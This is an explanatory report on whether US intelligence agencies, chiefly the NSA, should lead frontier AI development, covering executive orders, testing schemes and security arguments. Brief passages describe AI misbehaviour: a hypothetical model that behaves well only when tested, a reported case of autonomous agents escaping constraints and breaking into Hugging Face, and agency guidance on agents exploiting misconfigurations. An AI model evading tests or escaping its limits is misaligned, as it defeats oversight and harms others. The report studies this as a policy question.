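# Intelligence agencies such as the NSA as leads for frontier AI development

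## What intelligence agencies do and what leading an AI effort could mean

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build them. If the government took charge of this work, one candidate to lead it could be the intelligence services, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. As far as public sources show, no intelligence agency builds a frontier model today, so much of the evidence on whether they should lead AI development comes from their record in other fields.

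### Why a national project raises the question

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) proposed a national "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its first recommendation. The commission used AGI to mean systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. Congress had set up the commission to study the security side of economic ties with China, and all twelve members voted for the report.

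Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system of defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

Much of the talk of a national project comes from the commission's text, but the text does not propose putting the NSA in charge. Neither part of it mentions an intelligence agency. Companies would do the building, and the only official given a specific task is the secretary of defence. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an Army programme led by an officer of the Corps of Engineers.

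A national AI project would want staff it can trust with secrets, buildings and computers that foreign services cannot get into, and probably a budget that it need not publish in detail. Intelligence agencies come into the discussion because they already have all of these for their own purposes. Security matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, can run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government builds AGI itself, though the paper does not argue for or against this. It cites a finding by RAND, a policy research organisation, that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights unless the government helps.

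Since then the government has given an intelligence official a larger role in AI policy, but not in AI development. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a White House "Super Intelligence Force", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not work as a research laboratory.

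### The US intelligence community

The US intelligence community has eighteen member organisations. Two are independent agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Members of the IC* lists nine more in the defence department and seven in other departments and agencies.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed the post of director of national intelligence in 2004, according to ODNI's history, and its core task is still to make the agencies work together. The director heads the intelligence community, oversees its common budget programme and is the president's main adviser on intelligence, but has more power to coordinate the agencies than to command them. The CIA, which recruits human sources abroad, analyses intelligence of every kind and conducts covert action on the president's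 orders, has its own director. The NSA's director answers to the secretary of defence.

The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the military. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes it as a combat support agency within the Department of War, the name the defence department now uses. A project under the NSA would therefore sit in the defence secretary's chain of command, while a project under the Director of National Intelligence would not.

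The NSA has two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and electronic signals, which in practice includes breaking codes and getting into foreign networks. In its cybersecurity work, the agency protects the systems that carry US classified information, makes the codes that secure American weapons, and helps defence contractors keep intruders out. An older NSA flyer calls its staff the country's "codemakers and codebreakers". Both missions draw on the same knowledge, but a software flaw that helps one can hurt the other. When the agency opened a centre for AI security in 2023, the NSA's director also led US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, so one officer was in charge of attack, defence and interception.

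Britain's counterpart is GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters. It combines the same two missions and defends networks through its National Cyber Security Centre, but it answers to the foreign secretary rather than the defence ministry.

None of these agencies exists to build general-purpose technology. The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the standing order on US intelligence activities, opens with the country's need for good information about foreign powers and their plans. Agencies have built machines and software to meet that need, but most of a frontier model's uses and possible users would have nothing to do with intelligence.

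### How classified work runs

An AI project inside one of these agencies would fall under the rules for classified information. The US classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do to national security. A person needs a clearance to see material at a given level. The government grants clearances after a background investigation into areas such as finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and the NSA and the CIA also require a polygraph test. The process often takes months. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

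A security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but the need-to-know rule limits them to what their assigned task requires. Compartments narrow access further by restricting a subset of classified information to people specifically approved for it, whatever clearance they hold. People joining a compartment usually receive a briefing, sign an agreement and are added to an access list. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance may work near a Top Secret project for years without learning what it does.

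Compartmented work takes place in accredited rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and staff leave their phones and smartwatches outside. The computers in these rooms are on separate networks with no ordinary connection to the public internet, and files move between networks only through approved transfers. An AI researcher working there would be unable to download a new paper or software library directly, or post code for others to try. Anyone who wants to publish on related matters must first submit the text to the agency, whose reviewers remove what they judge to be classified. This duty covers conference talks as well as books, and it continues after the person leaves the job.

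Suppose a researcher in one compartment finds that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. A colleague training a different model in another compartment could use the result immediately, but even though she has the same clearance, she will learn of it only if someone with authority over the first compartment decides she needs to know. Researchers outside the agency will learn of it only if officials declassify the result and reviewers then approve a written account of it for release.

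### Five roles for an agency

An intelligence agency can have a hand in frontier AI without running anything. The table sets out five roles in rising order of control.

| Role | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The company, though a copy may run inside a government system | The company | The company on its model; the agency on its own use, which it mostly keeps secret |
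| Security adviser | The company | The company | The company on its research; the agency on threats and good practice |
| Tester | The company, which gives the agency access | The company | The company on its own tests; the agency on its tests, unless it classifies them |
| Gatekeeper | The company, on the agency's conditions | The agency | The company, within limits the agency sets |
| Owner or director | The agency, or a contractor acting for it | The agency | The agency, through classification and review before publication |

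An agency can fill several of these roles at once, and the NSA already fills the first three. As a customer, it wants "access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, as reported in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access can mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. The second option can put a copy of the weights on government machines, but the company still decides which version to supply and on what terms.

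A customer can also lose access to a model. Parts of the NSA went without Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration, which has since lifted the restrictions. The table ranks control over the models, but a customer with very little control can still put them to very serious use. Officials told the New York Times, according to Defense One, that the NSA was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

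Giving security advice is part of the NSA's defensive mission. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced an AI security centre in September 2023, after an agency study had identified theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The centre now has a new name, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its job as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". That covers the training data and the whole development process as well as the finished weights. The agency also publishes guidance for developers. As an adviser, it can warn a company that a foreign service is after its models, but the company decides how to respond and may have to act without seeing the intelligence behind the warning.

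Testing is the newest of the three, and dates from a June 2026 executive order that had the NSA measure how well AI models can hack. The company keeps the weights and decides on release. Whether the results will be published is unsettled. If the agency classifies them, the public won't know what it learned about a model, and the developer may not either, since officials may choose whether to inform the company, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out.

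Testing by a civilian agency does not guarantee open results either, as the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) shows. The letter addressed reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), had been told to stop publishing its findings, though it does not confirm those reports.

Moving from tester to gatekeeper is a large step, because the decision to release a model passes from the company to the state. No US agency has that power over frontier models in general, and the June order rules out mandatory licensing. So far, companies have done much of the gatekeeping themselves. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI had access to the model, but CISA, the civilian agency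 that defends federal networks and critical infrastructure, did not.

The export-control dispute over Mythos 5 came closer to state gatekeeping, because government restrictions affected who could use a commercial model. But those restrictions came from elsewhere in the administration, and the NSA was among the users who lost access. If the NSA were the gatekeeper, a company would need the agency's permission to sell a finished model, perhaps for each customer. The agency would probably also control publication, because it could allow a release on the condition that the company keep some results secret.

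Only the owner or director has custody, meaning physical and legal control of the weights, training compute and research results. This role also fully fits the term "lead agency", which means an agency with authority over a project's budget, staff, access rules and releases. A gatekeeper controls access rules and releases but does not hire or pay the people who build the model.

An agency could take this role without the government seizing a company. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and control the distribution of materials and facilities. If the government used the Act to monopolise the computing needed for frontier training, it could in effect end such training outside its own project while leaving the companies in private hands. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested,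 especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

An owner's powers can also be divided. In her design, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would approve or refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or expanding an existing model's permissions. An intelligence agency could then hold the weights and employ the staff but would still need the board's consent before each large step. The board would not by itself change who may publish. If the research began inside a classified programme, its results would stay classified until an official with the authority to declassify them did so, unless the law that set up the project provided another way to release them.

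## The authority US intelligence agencies now have over frontier AI

Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development of AI, as KUNR noted in October 2026. Most of what the intelligence agencies may do with frontier models therefore rests on presidential orders and memoranda, which a later president can revoke. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

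### From adviser to tester

The NSA's AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, began in 2023 by giving advice, while civilian agencies did most of the model testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that houses CAISI, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for informing the public about the tests.

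Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, divided the testing of models between civilian agencies and the NSA. The AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was to be the government's main contact for companies willing to submit models. If companies cooperated, it was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The NSA, working through its AI centre and in coordination with the institute, had 120 days to build a capability for fast classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to do similar work on nuclear and radiological risks. Biden did not ask the NSA's director to decide which models needed scrutiny.

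Trump acted in June 2026. His administration had sped up its work on testing AI models after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

In May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order hours before the planned announcement. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Under that draft, companies could have volunteered a new model for 90 days of government study before its public release, and the NSA would have run classified evaluations. A former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from companies to examine a model but now felt ready to do it themselves.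 The version Trump signed on 2 June shortened the government's early access and kept the NSA's central role.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the testing scheme. It gave three departments sixty days to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a way for companies to offer models early. The departments are the Treasury, the defence department acting through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST). The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence.

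The classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments must also set a threshold on it, and a model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceives its developers, might score below the threshold and fall outside the scheme.

The NSA's director determines which models count, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the defence department. Nothing in the text lets these officials overrule the NSA's director. The Treasury, which shares the job of building the benchmark, is not on the list. NIST, the government's main civilian tester of AI, is consulted on how to measure models but is not on the list either, so it has no guaranteed say in which ones count.

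The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, not to a decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, and objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it. That reading is probably right in practice, since the order assigns no one else to apply the threshold. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can choose whether to tell outside researchers what they find.

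Under the scheme for companies, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to select those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids. The order contains no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

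Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. This limit applies only to powers claimed under section 3. A later clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

Section 2 of the order also gave the NSA a role in an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury. Agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators are to use it to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones they find and distribute patches in order of priority. The NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign networks, therefore helps run a clearinghouse that receives newly found flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal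 year.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a US company has a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, and the model breaks into well-defended networks during internal tests. The company plans to give a few banks and power companies access on 1 October and everyone else access on 1 November.

The company first decides whether to ask the government if its model is covered. It doesn't have to ask, and nothing in the order lets the NSA demand access. If the company does ask, the NSA will need access to run the benchmark, and the company may refuse or withdraw halfway through. The director then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold that the company may never have seen. The order gives the company no way to reject or appeal that decision.

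If the director designates the model as covered, officials can ask for access from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and power companies receive it. The company may decline, or it may offer only a week, because 30 days is the maximum. The company can also negotiate terms at this point, since the order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A company worried that a government employee might copy the weights would want those terms in a signed agreement, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

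The company can then decline to choose trusted partners jointly and keep its own list of banks and power companies instead. It can release the model to the public on 1 November even if the classified test results alarmed everyone who saw them.

Under the May draft, the government's window would have opened on 3 August, 90 days before public release. Under the signed order, it opens 61 days before public release in this example, because the 30 days are counted back from the day the trusted partners get the model. The cut from 90 days to 30 is therefore smaller than it looks for any company that releases in stages. The order's text has a gap for companies that release directly to the public without early partners.

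It is harder to judge how free the company is to decline. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives have said bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns surfaced afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while officials finished the framework. The administration had also made Anthropic suspend access to a model, acting outside the order. A company that has seen a competitor lose a product that way may well treat a voluntary request almost as an instruction. If so, the NSA benefits from pressure created by powers that other parts of the government hold.

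### The unpublished framework and open-weight models

The departments met their 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the rules with staff from those three companies and from Meta and Nvidia, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The administration still had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

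The public therefore knows about the framework only through people who attended meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), these people say that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define either phrase. Ramkumar's sources expected the rules to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought they might not cover Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is also unclear who the trusted partners are and whether any foreign government could be one.

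The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, alter and run. The Straits Times reported that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. As of August, however, the framework included a line that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

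The exclusion means the NSA loses advance notice of open-weight models, though it can still download them after release like anyone else. Advance notice matters more for these models than for closed ones, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy than as security policy. In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of the administration's interest in supporting American open-source AI and argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

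It is also unclear whether the scheme has started. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" when describing talks with developers about carrying out the June order. According to ExecutiveGov, he did not name the companies or confirm that any developer had given the NSA a model before its release. Access to all models would go well beyond the order, which offers temporary access to those above a threshold. The NSA also wants models below the threshold, partly because it intends to use them.

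### The June memorandum and the NSA's own changes

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, three days after the order, covers how agencies use AI. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The systems they adopt must be reliable, controllable and lawful. Agencies should also spread their purchases among suppliers so that no single company becomes indispensable, ExecutiveGov reported.

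The memorandum also tells agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA's director (acting through the agency's AI centre) share this work with industry. It could include information sharing, technical support, and joint testing, research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service. For example, NSA staff and company engineers could work together to secure a training cluster, though the company would still own the cluster and whatever it trained there.

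Since then the NSA has begun to advise on how AI systems behave as well as on how to protect them from theft. On 16 October NIST, CISA and the NSA's AI centre jointly published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, to build ways to shut agents down quickly, and to start or resume a training run only when leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment.

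The NSA is also reorganising. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency would form five mission centres, one of them for AI, and expected to begin in October. The change gives AI a place in the agency's structure alongside its work on China, but gives the agency no new legal power over companies.

Companies also bring findings to the NSA. In early December the agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. After consulting the companies, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office judged that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure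 company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details. The NSA acted here as a trusted adviser that learns of a danger early and warns others, but it also breaks foreign codes, and it heard of a possible new way to break them before the public did.

Meanwhile, the government's civilian AI testing has weakened. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). This decline would have increased the NSA's share of government testing even if the NSA's powers had stayed the same.

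### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Trump announced on 4 October gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, a different kind of authority. The group coordinates policy but does not build AI systems. Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

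None of the four comes from the NSA, and Clayton had run the intelligence community for only two months when Trump chose him. He spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in Trump's first term, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) noted that he has no background in the technology industry. Financial Express took the appointment as a sign of a national-security focus, and Clayton has called AI a national security issue. But his ideas about governing it seem to come from finance. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. His appointment is weak evidence that the intelligence agencies are taking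 over AI policy, because Trump may have chosen him more for his experience as a regulator than for his position as intelligence chief.

The force has to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Under its reported charter, Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Its report is to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of regulating too much.

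The force adopted its charter at its first meeting in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes the three committees set up at that meeting. Michael took reporting and response, Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Ferguson took law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's committee is to develop ways for companies to warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, will lead a study of risks. The meeting established the force for 120 days, which would run to about mid-February 2027.

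Clayton's group relies on other agencies for enforcement. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described a group focused on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. The Justice Department created its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October. That task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

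Much of the force's work so far concerns the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. Its members met the signatories in early December and agreed deadlines with them, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditor works for the company, and nothing in these terms gives Clayton's office access to a model, a test result or a training run. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

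Clayton's new post does not put him in charge of the NSA's testing either. The NSA's director has the power to designate models and answers to the defence secretary, not to Clayton. Clayton now has his own role in AI policy, which the director does not control.

### Where these powers fall on the scale

On the scale of five roles, almost everything the agencies have received sits on the lower three rungs.

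| Power | Basis | Role | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using frontier models from several suppliers | June 2026 memorandum and company contracts | Customer | The choice of which models to supply and on what terms |
| Advice on protecting models and data centres and on handling incidents | The NSA's defensive mission and the June 2026 memorandum | Security adviser | The choice of whether to follow it |
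| Classified benchmark and up to 30 days' early access | Executive Order 14409 | Tester | The right to decline access |
| Designating a covered frontier model | Executive Order 14409 | Tester | The right to release the model anyway |
| Joint choice of trusted partners | Executive Order 14409 | Tester, close to gatekeeper | The right to pick its own early customers |

Clayton's force is not in the table because it is a White House body, and its powers would pass to someone else if Trump chose a different chair.

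US intelligence agencies have no gatekeeping authority over frontier models, though helping to choose trusted partners comes close. An official who helps decide which bank gets a model in October is controlling access temporarily, with the company's consent. This would become real gatekeeping if companies had to submit covered models and wait for an answer. Section 3 as it stands could not impose either requirement because of the ban on mandatory licensing. Congress could add them, and so could a president who found the authority in another law.

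No US intelligence agency owns or directs frontier AI development. The June memorandum calls for faster development of AI for national security uses, so an agency may build tools for its own work. It also encourages joint research, which could bring the NSA into a company's data centre. But neither the memorandum nor the order gives an intelligence agency custody of a frontier model's weights, or a budget and staff to train one.

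## The case for giving the agencies the lead

The argument for putting an intelligence agency in charge of frontier AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models are becoming weapons for attacking computer networks, and foreign states want to steal them.
2. A private company cannot keep out a state that puts its full effort into the theft.
3. The intelligence agencies know how such states attack, because they do similar work themselves, and they already run classified computers with vetted staff.
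4. An agency can protect a model properly only if it has custody of it.
5. No other part of the government could do the job as well or as soon.

If all five claims hold, the intelligence agencies should have custody of the most capable models. They should probably also lead development, since whoever trains a model has to handle its weights.

This case is a reconstruction, because none of the proposals discussed below names the NSA or any other intelligence agency as the lead. They call for a government project of some kind, or for security at the standard the agencies use, and they mostly cover theft and the weakness of companies. They offer much less argument for why whoever protects the AI should also own it, or why the owner should be an intelligence agency rather than the Energy Department or the Army.

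Events in 2026 made the claim about weapons easier to believe. On the day Trump signed the June order, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. In July, autonomous systems from OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

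### What the main advocates propose

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series published by Leopold Aschenbrenner in June 2024, brought the idea of a government AGI project to a wide audience. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option.

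The government would not have to employ the researchers. Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI labs, and compares the arrangement to the defence department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The intelligence community would help secure the venture, and the NSA "or similar" would keep trying to break in to find weaknesses. He does not say which agency would lead.

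Harris and Harris (2025) come closer to a working plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Their firm, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at leading labs. They also asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should be in charge of a national project. They concluded that if one department oversees it, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation. A footnote lists the NSA as one of several supporting bodies, along with the CIA, Cyber Command and DARPA, the defence department's research agency.

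Because most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, Harris and Harris limit the lead department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, the chain of command and control over the AI systems. The labs would still build the models.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology competition with China, called for several "moonshot" programmes at once in a January 2025 memo on AGI, one of its *Memos to the President*. One programme would be a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI czar. The memo does not name the NSA, and it leaves the government to decide on nationalisation. The incoming czar at the time was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, as KUNR notes. The informal title has since passed to Jay Clayton,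 the Director of National Intelligence, who would now oversee the cluster under the same design. The think tank did not argue for putting the Director in that role, which would result from a single appointment.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated and placing the most dangerous ones under strict state control. Developers of the most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and federally cleared staff, and a new classification system would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, thinks a full Manhattan-style programme may not be necessary. For the NSA, he endorses a much smaller task set out in a bill called the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the agency's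 AI centre write a security playbook. He says the playbook's success would depend on cooperation from the FBI, which is responsible for catching spies who target labs on US soil.

In 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for security considerations to count for more when the government evaluates models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based largely on unnamed sources. Nothing in the report suggests that either man wanted an agency to build or hold a frontier model. Cairncross and other officials had also requested the halt to CAISI's publications, which some in the administration took as a sign that he and his allies wanted more say over testing. The June order was a win for Cairncross and Bessent, but it offered less early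 access than earlier drafts had, a cut that Mondaq describes as a compromise with opponents of regulation.

Clayton's own argument is about speed. The Korea Times reported that he told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high," and argued that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers. This supports an American lead, but it applies equally to private labs and a government project.

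### Protecting the weights

The risk of theft is the main argument in all of these proposals except the think tank's. In *lock down the labs*, his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner says spies would want both the weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind the next generation of models. He thinks stealing these secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. They also need protection years earlier than the weights do, because labs work them out long before they train the model that matters.

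He gives two reasons why companies will fail at this. The first is competition. If security slows a lab's research by 10 percent, the lab loses ground to its rivals, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay. This is a good argument for making all labs meet the same security standard, which a regulator could do without owning the labs.

The second reason is that even a willing company may not be able to protect its model weights. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that China would probably still get the weights after an all-out private effort, if it made them its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. Much of the case for going beyond private security rests on guesses like this one, because nobody has publicly tested a lab against a state's full effort. There is better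 evidence that the labs' security was weak to begin with. In 2024 Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, put itself at level 0 on its own scale. He thought a lab would need level 4 to have even a chance against the most capable states. Harris and Harris found that most labs had improved somewhat by 2025, but not enough.

Harris and Harris also raise the risk of sabotage. They toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take six months to a year. If an attack closes the secure data centre, a country in a race has to stop work or move it to a less secure site, where the weights are easier to steal.

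The hardware has weaknesses too. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of the small controller chips that monitor servers, and whoever takes over such a chip gains privileged access to the server, even when it is off. Attackers can also learn from the signals that equipment leaks. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out a small AI model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone.

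The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab is harder to assess. Some cases are public, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but the broader claim depends on anonymous interviews and a heavily redacted text.

The agencies know about methods of attack that companies cannot learn about elsewhere. Some of these methods are secret, and engineers cannot design against methods they have never heard of. A former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he would not consider an AI chip safe from a state attacker unless the NSA or CIA had helped to design it. Harris and Harris want the intelligence community involved from the start of the design, because some protections, such as the distance between the servers and the outer walls, are part of the building and cannot be added later. This is a strong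 argument for involving the agencies early, but the NSA could help design the chip without owning the cluster.

### Warning of foreign projects and attacks

Unlike companies, US intelligence agencies can lawfully spy on Chinese labs. In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) about the agency's efforts to prepare for AGI. The newspaper identified preventing technological surprise as a central aim. Earlier that year, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caught OpenAI off guard. Ellis also admitted that the intelligence community had not historically monitored technological targets well enough, so this argument relies on a capability that the agencies are still trying to build.

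Good warning would matter most when a project's leaders have to make a decision about safety. Aschenbrenner imagines that tests on a new model give ambiguous results, and the leaders consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Whoever decides would need both the test results and the intelligence, possibly within days, and an agency that ran the project would have both in house.

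Better intelligence on Chinese progress could also slow a race down. Harris and Harris argue that it might give the United States the option of not building superintelligence if it seemed unlikely that anyone could control it. Without that intelligence, a president would have to guess whether stopping would give China the lead.

They also want the agencies to do much more than supply reports. They argue that defences alone cannot protect a national project, so it must work from the start with teams that hunt for spies and disrupt rival AI programmes abroad. They accept that this could lead to escalation. A civilian department could not easily run such operations, so this part of their plan best supports giving intelligence agencies a central role. They would still leave ownership of the project with the Department of Energy.

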